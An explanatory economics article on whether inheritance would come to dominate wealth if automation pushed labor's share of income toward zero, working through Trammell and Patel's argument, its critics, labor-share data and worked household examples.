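# Inheritance and the Passing On of Wealth in an Automated Economy

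## Income from work, income from capital, and how wealth passes between generations

Inheritance is the passing of property at death, most often from parents to children. Economists tend to study it together with gifts between living relatives, because a parent can pass the same house to the same child either as a gift or in a will. For most people, inheritances and gifts matter less than a job. Work provides the largest part of household income in the United States, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026).

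Automation could change that. If machines came to do most work, most income would go to the people who own the machines, and what people inherit or receive as gifts could matter more than anything they earn. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Labor's share of income, meaning the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, falls close to zero.
2. People without capital can then no longer build it, because they have little or no pay to save.
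3. Owners of capital pass it on, and their heirs keep it.
4. Policy does not intervene.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that families who are rich when machines take over work will stay rich, and that nearly everyone else will have no way to join them. The essay builds on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty held that inequality tends to grow through the generations unless redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future.

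The argument depends on all four premises. Labor's share of income could become very small while wages stayed high enough to save from, because a small share of an enormous income can still be a lot of money. Trammell's definition of full automation allows for this: machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant, but people may still work and absolute wages may even be very high. Heirs might squander what they inherit. Governments might tax large estates or hand out capital, and whether they do is a political choice that technology does not determine.

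The list also leaves out the assumption that people will go on owning capital at all. One commenter on the essay doubts this, arguing that fast technological change will keep creating new kinds of capital, that AI systems will know more about them than human investors do, and that the human share of all capital will drift toward zero. If that is right, having a rich parent will not be much of an advantage either.

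### One household's accounts

Suppose a household has an income of $100,000 a year. Its two adults earn $70,000 of that at their jobs. The other $30,000 comes from what they own. They have $300,000 in shares and bonds, which pay dividends and interest, and a $300,000 house with no mortgage, which saves them the rent they would otherwise pay a landlord. (National accounts treat that saved rent as income too.)

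Capital is everything that helps to produce goods and services apart from people's labor: the house, say, and the machines and software of the companies in which the household has shares. Wealth is the value of what someone owns, minus debts. A factory is capital, and a share in the company that runs it is wealth. This household's wealth is $600,000, and the other quantities follow from there:

- The labor share is the fraction of income that comes from work, here 70%. The capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, here 30%. Together they make 100%.
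- The return on capital, *r*, is a year's income from capital as a percentage of its value. The household gets $30,000 on $600,000, so *r* is 5%.
- The growth rate, *g*, is the yearly growth of income. Say it is 2%.
- The wealth-income ratio is total wealth divided by one year's income, here 6.

For a country, replace the household's income with national income and its wealth with all private wealth. The definitions stay the same.

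The capital share of income equals the rate of return, *r*, times the wealth-income ratio, so a 5% return and a ratio of 6 give a capital share of 30%. If incomes rise 2% a year, the household's income will grow from $100,000 to $102,000 next year, and its wealth must grow from $600,000 to $612,000 to keep the ratio at 6. The household therefore has to reinvest $12,000, which is 40% of its income from capital. If it spends that money instead, its wealth stays at $600,000 but falls relative to its income and to the wealth of families who reinvested.

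Few real households look like this one. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. By Barr's figures, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the top 10% hold 59% and the top 0.1% hold 15%.

### Where the United States stands

In September 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that the labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In December it reported 52.7% for the third quarter.

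The figure covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of gross domestic product. It leaves out government, nonprofit organizations and owner-occupied housing. Pay includes benefits as well as wages. The income of self-employed people is hard to divide between work and capital, since nobody can observe how much of a plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector.

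A falling labor share does not always mean falling pay. The share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labor cost per unit rose 1.4% across US business while the price rose 4.7%, so the labor share fell by about 3%, or a little under two percentage points. Hourly pay rose 3.5% over the same year but fell 0.3% after inflation. The rest of the price of a unit, including profits, rose 8.8%.

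*‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gap between productivity and pay to gains that largely predate the AI boom. The record low in labor's share should therefore not be read as the first sign of AI taking over from workers. Still, Daco sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50%.

By another measure, workers' share of US income has already fallen below half. The Commerce Department compares workers' pay and benefits with all the income the country produces, and its figure for the third quarter was 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

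Under either measure, owners receive only part of the other half. Some of it replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and some goes to governments as sales and property taxes. The Commerce Department's figure for workers' pay also leaves out what the self-employed earn by their own work. Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20% and 40% historically, with a recent reading as high as 44% for US businesses outside farming. The household's 30% is in the middle of the historical range.

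If the capital share rose, the owners of companies would gain most. An ordinary house does not help produce chips or robots, and Trammell expects cheap housing to gain very little from a leap in automation, while the income of firms should grow a great deal. Stock ownership is therefore a better guide to who would gain than wealth in general, and it is far more concentrated. Trammell's breakdown of public stock ownership is for 2023. The second column uses the Federal Reserve's quarterly series *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* for early 2026. Its figure for the top 1% comes from a Motley Fool summary of the Fed's data on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country, and the figure for the next 9% is the remainder.

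| Households, by wealth | Trammell, 2023 | Federal Reserve data, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 39% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 1.1% |

The difference in dates does not explain the gap, because the Federal Reserve's figures for 2023 put the top 1% at about 49% and the 40% of households below the top tenth at about 12%. Trammell's figures therefore give this upper-middle group only half of what it owns. The shares also depend on what counts as owning stock. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) gives the top tenth 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, which leaves out workers whose only shares are in a retirement plan. Still, no version of the numbers gives the bottom half more than about 1%.

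To forecast incomes, Trammell uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Unequal returns would push the US figure above 0.75, since about half of what the poorest half of Americans own is real estate, while Trammell thinks the Gini for stocks is well over 0.9.

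### Three illustrative cases

The effects of inheritance depend on *r* and *g* as well as on the capital share. The three cases below illustrate this with specific numbers and are not forecasts. The last column shows the average household wealth that corresponds to an average household income of $100,000.

| Case | Labor share | Capital share | *r* | *g* | Wealth-income ratio | Wealth per $100,000 of income |
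|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 70% | 30% | 5% | 2% | 6 | $600,000 |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 5% | 95% | 5% | 3% | 19 | $1,900,000 |
| Automated case with high returns | 5% | 95% | 30% | 20% | about 3.2 | about $317,000 |

The present-day case is the household above. Both automated cases assume that owners of capital receive 95% of national income, but they differ in the rate of return. If returns stay at 5%, generating that much income takes wealth worth nineteen years of national income. If capital returns 30% a year, about three years' worth is enough, so a country could be almost fully automated with a lower wealth-income ratio than it has today. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that wealth has stopped mattering. Trammell thinks that interest rates in a fully automated world would probably be many times higher than 5%, which favors the high-returns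 case, but nobody has seen such an economy, so the ordinary-returns case is still worth considering.

The cases also differ in how much an heir can spend from an inheritance. A sum of $100,000 yields $5,000 a year in both the present-day case and the automated case with ordinary returns, and $30,000 in the automated case with high returns. An heir who wants the inheritance to keep pace with everyone else's income has to reinvest enough for it to grow at *g*, which leaves $3,000, $2,000 and $10,000 a year to spend, respectively.

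If nobody saves out of wages, owners as a group must reinvest a share *g*/*r* of their capital income for their wealth to keep pace with the economy. That share is 40% in the present-day case and 60% and 67% in the two automated cases. Both automated cases therefore assume very thrifty owners. If that much saving is doubtful, so are the growth rates, because an economy that grows by accumulating capital grows more slowly when people save less.

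If labor's share of national income fell from 70% to 5%, national income would have to be fourteen times as large for workers as a group to earn what they earn now.

### What parents pass on

Parents give their children schooling, habits, contacts and genes as well as money, which can pass as a bequest at death or as a gift during life. How much of today's wealth was passed on in these two ways depends on how inherited wealth is defined. Bequests and gifts would work the same way in an economy without wages, because an heir does not need a job to receive dividends from inherited shares.

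The timing of inheritance would matter more. Today, by the time their parents die, many people have spent decades putting part of their pay into a house or a pension. Without pay, children would have to wait for their parents' money. Trammell points out that if people also live longer, someone could be poor for most of their life and then become many times richer in the last two or three decades. Parents who expected this would presumably give earlier, so gifts during life might exceed bequests.

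A parent who pays for a child's degree is mostly buying the child higher wages. If work pays next to nothing, the degree adds little to the child's income, though it might still be worth having for its own sake. The same goes for most of what genes contribute to income, since a talent for surgery or for selling insurance is valuable because someone will pay for the work.

The household's accounts show how much more a child's income would depend on inheritance after automation. If its only child earns what the parents earned from work and inherits nothing, then, leaving growth aside, the child has 70% of the parents' income in the present-day case and 5% in either automated case. If there are two children with those same earnings and they split the estate equally, each has 85% of the parents' income in the present-day case but only 52.5% in the automated ones, whereas an only child who inherited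 the whole estate would match the parents' income in every case.

Habits and contacts that help a person get and keep a job, such as punctuality or an uncle who knows someone at the firm, lose their value along with the job. But thrift doesn't depend on wages, and neither does a family friend who can get you a stake in a promising private company. Trammell writes that the importance of passing on knowledge, culture and genes will "all fade away", leaving only the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they hand over. I think that overstates it, because the same essay argues that over the long run the world goes to those who start rich, save the most and take the right amount of risk. If patience runs in families, whether by upbringing or by genes, it would matter more in an automated economy than it does now, because an heir who spends the capital has no wages to rebuild it from.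 Rich parents who doubt their children's patience can use a trust, a legal arrangement that lets heirs live on a fortune without the right to spend it quickly.

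## Whether labor's share of income could collapse

Both automated cases assume a labor share of 5%. American workers have received about half of national income or more since official statistics began, so a fall to 5% would be far larger than any change on record. Whether it could happen depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines, and whether building more machines remains profitable when there are already a great many.

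### When more capital means a smaller share

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

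Labor's share of income falls as capital per worker grows if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Suppose capital per worker doubles. Firms will use the extra machines only at a lower price. If the elasticity is 1, the return on each machine halves relative to wages, so the owners' share of income does not change. If it is below 1, the return falls by more than half, and owners get a smaller share even though they own twice as much. If it is above 1, the return falls by less than half and their share grows.

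A production function, a formula that calculates income from amounts of capital and labor, gives the size of the effect. Capital (K), labor (L) and income are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so all three equal 1 today. The weights, 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labor, match today's shares of income.

- Elasticity 0.5: income = 1 / (0.3/K + 0.7/L)
- Elasticity 1: income = K^0.3 × L^0.7
- Elasticity 2: income = (0.3√K + 0.7√L)²

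If capital quadruples while labor stays the same, the terms in the bracket at an elasticity of 0.5 are 0.075 for capital and 0.7 for labor, so capital's share is 0.075/0.775, or 9.7%. At an elasticity of 2 the terms are 0.6 and 0.7, and capital's share is 46%. The table gives the results for the average household, whose wealth rises from $600,000 to $2.4 million.

| Elasticity | Income from work | Income from capital | Capital share | Return on capital |
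|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $70,000 | $30,000 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | $116,500 | $12,500 | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | $106,100 | $45,500 | 30% | 1.9% |
| 2 | $91,000 | $78,000 | 46% | 3.25% |

Wages are higher than today in every row, including the one where labor's share falls, but more complex models do not guarantee this. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI competes with workers for tasks, and both work alongside other capital. More AI lowers labor's share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about 3.

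### Piketty's reading of the past

Piketty's explanation of rising inequality needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. In his account, the rich save, capital grows faster than income, the return on it falls only a little, and owners take a growing share of income. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, by the economist Matthew Rognlie (2015), and an earlier note explain how diminishing returns could prevent this. Piketty concedes the possibility but thinks diminishing returns are too weak.

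Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it dropped to 0.3 after they corrected for choices of method and for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others.

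Piketty's argument also needs a higher elasticity than it first seems to, because owners can spend or save only their income after depreciation. Suppose machines lose 10% of their value a year, and extra capital lowers the yearly income from a dollar of machinery from 15 cents to 12. The return falls by a fifth before depreciation but by three-fifths after it, from 5% to 2%. An elasticity a little above 1 before depreciation can therefore be below 1 after it.

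Rognlie then found that across the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010, housing's part of the capital share after depreciation rose from about 3% of income to 9%, while the part from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%. Outside housing, the share dropped steeply in the 1970s and later recovered. In the United States, most of that swing came from changes in firms' markups over cost, and little came from the amount of equipment or buildings. Housing's share grew because land became scarcer and building more expensive, which raised rents by more than enough to make up for the smaller quantity of housing. That is close to the opposite of Piketty's mechanism, in which owners gain because capital becomes abundant.

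Piketty's main evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was low relative to income and the capital share dipped too, whereas an elasticity below 1 should have pushed the share up. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that after the wars both countries could add machines for a while without running short of uses for them. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), Piketty described his work as institutionalist and inequality as a political construction, the result of choices that societies can reverse. That view does not depend on a particular elasticity.

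### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel agree with the critics that labor has been the bottleneck in the past. Otherwise, they argue, inventors would have focused on making capital more productive. With a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same job, a 1% improvement in the robots is worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers. Yet inventors have mostly saved labor. They also argue that if capital could have fully replaced labor, better technology would have made growth accelerate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

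Those who expect labor's share to collapse think automation will remove the reason for capital's diminishing returns. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands, and if owners keep adding capital anyway, its return eventually falls so far that together they earn less than before. But robots that can operate, repair and build other robots don't need human hands, so they stay useful as they multiply. Once that is true of the whole economy, labor and capital become substitutes and the share of income paid to robot owners rises toward 100%.

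The argument that labor's share of income could collapse assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a measure of how easily machines can replace workers, will change. Estimates from economies in which nearly every machine needed an operator therefore neither refute nor support it. The argument depends on what machines will be able to do and whether people will accept machine-made goods and services in place of those made by people.

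An elasticity above 1 would not produce the automated cases quickly. With the elasticity-2 formula, a 95% capital share would require nearly 2,000 times as much capital per worker as today. Reaching that level would take more than 250 years if capital per worker grew 3% a year, and about 42 years at 20%. Even if machines and workers were perfect substitutes, moving from today's shares to 95% would require 44 times as much capital per worker.

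Automation can also reduce labor's share without any such buildup of capital. When machines take over people's tasks, the weight on capital in the formula rises. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.95, capital would take 95% of income even with no more capital than exists now. New tasks for people lower the weight again. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share dips while AI spreads and then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation. Those figures depend on how much automation the model assumes, so they show that a partial fall is possible, but not that it is likely.

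### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and that capital's share of income will then rise. But he argues that the share could go from 30% to 40% to 70% and stop short of 100%.

Albrecht argues that labor's share can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, so that no task remains at which people have even a relative advantage, or if capital grows without limit relative to labor. His claim that perfect substitution makes labor worthless is too strong, because a worker could still earn whatever it costs to have a machine do the same job. Labor's share would approach zero only as those machines became very cheap or very numerous, so even with perfect substitution the outcome would depend on how many machines people build.

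Savers will keep adding capital only while it earns the return they require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. If the return drops below that, they spend their money instead. For capital to grow without limit, the return has to stay above that requirement no matter how much capital accumulates.

In the elasticity-2 formula, the return falls from 5% toward a floor of 1.5% as capital grows. If savers require 3%, they stop adding capital when there is about 5.4 times as much as today. By then capital's share is 50%, and income from work is 40% higher than now. But if better technology tripled the income from any given amount of capital and labor, the floor would be 4.5%. These savers would then never stop adding capital, and labor's share would keep falling.

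Albrecht grants that Trammell and Patel's self-replicating factories make endless capital accumulation more likely. Robots that build robots could need fewer human operators, get around shortages of energy and materials, cost less to replace and be moved to wherever returns are highest. He questions whether these effects are strong enough to sustain it, and nobody has the numbers to settle that. He also allows that savers might accept lower returns as they get richer, which would help capital keep growing.

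Albrecht's most original point is that the fast progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines outdated. Suppose a saver who requires a 3% return buys a robot for $100,000, and the robot loses 30% of its value in a year through wear and the arrival of better models. The robot then has to earn $33,000 a year, with $3,000 going to the saver's return and $30,000 covering the lost value. He thinks 30% is plausible for advanced AI hardware, and Trammell and Patel cite the same figure for graphics processors. The old rule of thumb for capital in general is 5% to 10%.

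This argument is weaker over a long period than it looks. A robot that loses value because a better one has come out still does the same work, and the lower price that hurts its owner helps the next buyer. If next year's robot does the same work for $70,000 and prices keep falling at that rate, a saver's dollar buys about 1.4 times as much robot each year, while the required 33% doesn't change. Obsolescence can hold accumulation back for a time, but it can't stop it permanently unless the value of what robots make falls about as fast as their price.

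The possible outcomes differ greatly for heirs. The last column of the table covers the case where the only child from the household's accounts inherits nothing.

| Outcome | Capital share | What has to be true | Child's income as a share of the parents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable share | 30–40% | Machines still need people, and the elasticity stays at or below about 1 | 60–70% |
| High but bounded share | perhaps 50–80% | The elasticity exceeds 1, but returns eventually fall to what savers require, or people keep a good part of the tasks | 20–50% |
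| Share near one | close to 100% | Returns stay above what savers require however much capital there is, or machines take over nearly every task | close to zero |

Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to a capital share near one and skip the bounded outcome, where the economy might spend a long time even if it is headed further. He also thinks taxing capital during that time would mostly hurt workers.

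Land could be one reason why returns eventually fall, since nobody can build more of it, but a shortage of land would not protect labor's share. If robots did nearly all the work and land ran short, the rent would go to landowners, who can leave land to their children as easily as stock. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, not counting urban land, receive about 5% of world income. They expect that figure to stay low for a long time and to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

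### What people would still pay people for

Machine-made goods might lose value because people have enough of them. Trammell models this possibility in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, according to the formula 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L). Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1, so the taste for human services is mild. If prices follow the value of one more unit of each, spending on machine-made goods is proportional to K × 10e^−K and spending on human services to L × e^−L.

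If labor (L) stays at 1, human services take 9% of spending when capital (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. At that point, one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing, while one more concert still has some value.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas thinks that spending will move this way. He cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated one 21% more. Imas claims only that labor's share will not shrink to zero, not that it will hold at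 its present level.

The art prints are weak evidence for that, because they show only that people pay extra for a unique object with a human maker, not how much of a country's income would go to such things. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of output. Nursing, teaching and childcare, which Imas also counts, are far larger, but nobody knows how much of the demand for human nurses comes from wanting a human rather than wanting good nursing.

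Trammell doubts that the taste for human work will keep labor's share high in the long run, and gives several reasons:

- Other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches, patented products and newly invented goods, and could take the spending instead.
- Human services cost the customer time. If a machine-made evening is much better, many people would not take the human-made one for free.
- Inventors keep finding new things for capital to make. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because other companies developed new drinks instead of making endless amounts of one rival.

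He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households do spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Labor's share of income fell anyway, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

In the two automated cases, the need for reinvestment limits how far demand for human services could raise labor's share of income. Reinvestment takes 57% of national income with ordinary returns and 63% with high returns. If machines build the new machines unaided, none of that money goes to wages, so labor's share could be at most 43% or 37%, even if people spent the rest entirely on human work. A 5% labor share would already allow for substantial spending on human services such as concerts, since it means that about an eighth of all consumption goes to people's work.

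A labor share that stays above zero might not help most people. Trammell points out that a few star entertainers could earn most of it, and that inheritance would matter about as much with a labor share stuck below 5% as with a share of zero.

### What the recent figures show about AI

The US labor share has hit record lows in 2026, but most of its fall happened before generative AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the labor share for businesses outside farming was 66.2% in late 1960, has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, and was 53.7% in early 2026.

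Part of the latest drop may come from tariffs. Suppose a product sells for $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. If a new tariff adds $5 to the price, the labor share falls from 60% to 57%, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes such taxes in the total when it calculates labor's share. Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, excludes them in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026). By this measure, the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Prakken's data end with the first quarter of 2026, before the two lowest readings in the official series.

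A falling labor share is a poor marker of whether firms have adopted AI agents, although Prakken calls it the surefire one. Other things can lower it too. Roytburg reports that profit margins reached a record 14.9% of output in the second quarter, and higher markups would lower labor's share even if no machine replaced anyone. A shift of investment toward short-lived hardware would also lower it. The official share is based on income before depreciation, and a company that has to replace its chips every few years needs more of its revenue to maintain its equipment, which doesn't make its owners richer.

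In November, Barr said AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He thinks much depends on whether competition makes AI a cheap commodity or a few companies keep the gains.

A steady labor share would not rule out a later collapse. As long as firms need people for some essential part of the work, cheaper machines make that part more valuable, and Trammell and Patel note that labor's share could even rise. The fall they predict would begin only when that need ends, so earlier figures are of little use for estimating how far the share would drop.

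## Building wealth from wages, and what happens when wages shrink

Under the second premise, people without capital can no longer build it once labor's share of income has collapsed. A smaller share alone doesn't establish this, because wages can rise while the share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) attribute 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labor's share, and they estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve countries they studied.

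A fall in workers' share of national income to 5% would be a much harder test. If it happened at once, workers' total pay would take about 89 years to get back to today's level with growth of 3% a year, and about 15 years with growth of 20%. Even then, workers would be saving out of 5% of national income, and whether they could catch up with people who already own capital would depend on what the owners do.

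### How one generation's savings raise the next one's pay

Economists call the usual route from wages to wealth the overlapping-generations mechanism. Young workers save part of their pay, and banks and pension funds invest it in machines and buildings. When those workers retire, they live on the savings. The next generation uses the machines to produce and earn more, so it can save too. Trammell considers this the main way wealth now moves between generations. Even a child who inherits nothing benefits, because capital that other people's parents built up raises the child's wages.

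Full automation makes it hard to build wealth from wages, because robots that run without workers don't raise anyone's pay, and people who earn little can't save much.

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, model an economy in which machines replace only the young. People do unskilled work when young and save half their pay, by buying machines and by training. In old age they earn money from their machines and skills and spend all of it. Machines can do everything the unskilled young do, but they make skilled people more productive. Sachs and Kotlikoff then suppose that every machine unexpectedly becomes ten times as productive.

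The table follows four generations in the model's units of output. I have worked out the spending rows from the paper's figures for pay and output. Welfare is the square root of spending when young multiplied by spending when old. (The paper gives young workers and machines together a weight of 0.5 in production, but its numbers fit a weight of 0.6.)

| | Before the change | Old when machines improve | Young when machines improve | Later generations |
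|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when young | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Spending when young | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Spending when old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |
| Lifetime welfare | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

People who are already old get a windfall because they own the machines and the skills. Young people's pay halves and they save half as much, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and less training, and its pay is lower still. Output settles 25% above its old level, but everyone born after the generation that got the windfall is worse off.

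Later generations spend more over their lives than people did before the change, but 95% of that spending comes in old age. They are worse off because they are poor when young. With the other numbers unchanged, the result would reverse if people were patient enough to save more than two-thirds of their pay. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that better robots are more likely to hurt the young when saving is low, and that a large improvement can help later generations where a small one harms them.

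The model is milder than full automation in one respect, because training still raises earnings. Skilled people's earnings rise from the same as unskilled people's to ten times as much. In the two automated cases, training would no longer be a way to save. It could become a worse way to save well before that. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study an economy in which junior tasks teach the skills that later pay well, so automating those tasks can cut young workers off from the experience they need.

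### If parents pass something on

Sachs and Kotlikoff's result depends on their assumption that the old leave nothing to their children. In *Automation and Welfare*, Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024) reproduced the model with a smaller, 35% improvement in machines, and young people's pay fell from 2.82 to 2.61. When they then assumed that parents care about their children's welfare, bequests could spread the gains to every later generation without government help, provided that parents cared enough.

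The young end up poorer, as in the original model, unless parents give their children's welfare enough weight relative to their own. That weight must exceed 1/(1 + R), where R is the amount one unit of savings turns into a generation later. With an R of 2.8, the threshold is about 26%.

Economists disagree about whether real families would pass that test. Ghazanchyan and colleagues point out that about half of households plan to leave an estate. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, consider the evidence against this kind of altruism very strong. Both could be right, since a parent who plans to leave a house may not leave a larger estate when the children's pay falls. If half of families pass the test, automation's gains reach the children of that half, while the other half still depend on wages.

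Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government make the missing transfer. In their example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps, keeps those machines, and pays the income from them to each new generation of young people. Every generation is then better off than before the change.

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020) argue in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* that if people save only out of wages, robots that hold wages down also cut off the money for building more robots, and growth stops. Adding bequests did not restart growth, but this result is weaker than it sounds because that version assumes a unit of savings yields only about half a unit 25 years later. With the R of 2.8 above, their formula gives lasting growth if parents value their children's welfare as much as their own. Gasteiger and Prettner say they aim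 to show how much depends on who saves, not to predict stagnation.

A model with both worker and capitalist families bears more directly on inheritance than a model with only one kind. Sasaki's *Automation Technology, Economic Growth, and Income Distribution in an Economy with Dynasties* includes both. In the model, workers' holdings of traditional capital stay constant no matter how patient the workers are.

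### Forty years of saving 15%

Suppose a household with average pay and no inheritance saves 15% of that pay for 40 years and reinvests all the returns. Its pay rises in line with national income. At the end, its wealth as a multiple of one year's average income is:

0.15 × labor share × (e^(40(*r* − *g*)) − 1) / (*r* − *g*)

Here e is about 2.718, the base of continuous growth. In the present-day case, 0.15 × 0.7 is 0.105 and the rest of the formula comes to 77.3, so the household's wealth is 0.105 × 77.3, or about 8.1 years' worth of income. Average wealth is 6 years' worth, so the saver has 135% of the average.

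The table gives the results in dollars for a final year in which average household income is $100,000. In the last row, *r* is still 30% but *g* is 28%.

| Case | Saved in the final year | Saver's wealth | Average wealth | Saver relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | $10,500 | $812,000 | $600,000 | 135% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | $750 | $46,000 | $1,900,000 | 2.4% |
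| Automated case with high returns | $750 | $402,000 | $317,000 | 127% |
| High returns, but *r* only 2 points above *g* | $750 | $46,000 | $317,000 | 15% |

With ordinary returns, a household that saved all of its pay for 40 years would reach only 16% of average wealth. At the 15% rate, it would need nearly 200 years to reach the average.

High returns help people without capital catch up only if people with capital are less thrifty than they are. With a 30% return, the saver reaches 127% of average wealth on the same low pay because owners are assumed to spend a third of their return, so average wealth grows at only 20% a year. The saver spends none of the return and so gains on the owners every year for 40 years. An owner with $1 billion would have to spend $100 million a year to fit this assumption. If owners spent only a fifteenth of their returns, as in the last row, the saver would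 end up with 15% of the average, and if they spent nothing, with about 9%.

The 127% also depends heavily on the assumption that returns arrive and are reinvested continuously. If they arrive once a year, the figure drops to 67%. The same change barely affects the other rows, which become 130%, 2.4% and 13%.

Thrifty heirs also benefit from the gap between *r* and *g*. In the high-returns case with continuous reinvestment, someone who started with average wealth and spent none of the returns would have about 55 times the average after 40 years. How far the saver's relative position would slip depends on whether whole families could keep reinvesting all their returns, and whether large fortunes earn better returns than small ones.

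### Founding a firm or buying a home

Founders can get rich without saving much. When a new firm grows quickly, it takes customers from older firms, and much of the gain goes to the people who started it or joined early. Trammell argues that this is why the largest new fortunes don't all go to people who were already the largest investors, and that it will end once machines do the entrepreneurs' work. An AI system that founds a company is itself capital, so the gain goes to whoever owns the system.

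Cheap AI workers could make founding a company easier for a while, since one person could do work that used to take a staff. But rivals could hire the same AI workers, so a founder would still need something they lacked. If AI supplies the ideas and the labor, that is likely to be money. The most valuable firms may be the hardest to start. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, because training the most advanced models is so expensive that a handful of companies dominate the market.

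It is also getting harder for small investors to buy into US companies. By Trammell's figures, private firms, whose shares ordinary investors usually can't buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. He advises anyone who wants to catch up to start or join a private AI firm and take unusually large risks, but he concedes that most people who do so will probably go bust, so this route can work for only a few people and can't replace wages as a way to build wealth.

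Buying a home is the more common route, but paying off a mortgage puts wages into an asset that may do badly. The average household's $300,000 house saves it $15,000 a year in rent, a return of 5%. If the rent stayed the same while other investments returned 30%, a buyer looking for income would pay only about $50,000 for the house. The owner could still live in it but could no longer sell it for enough to buy a worthwhile stake in anything else. An owner with a large mortgage would owe more than the house was worth.

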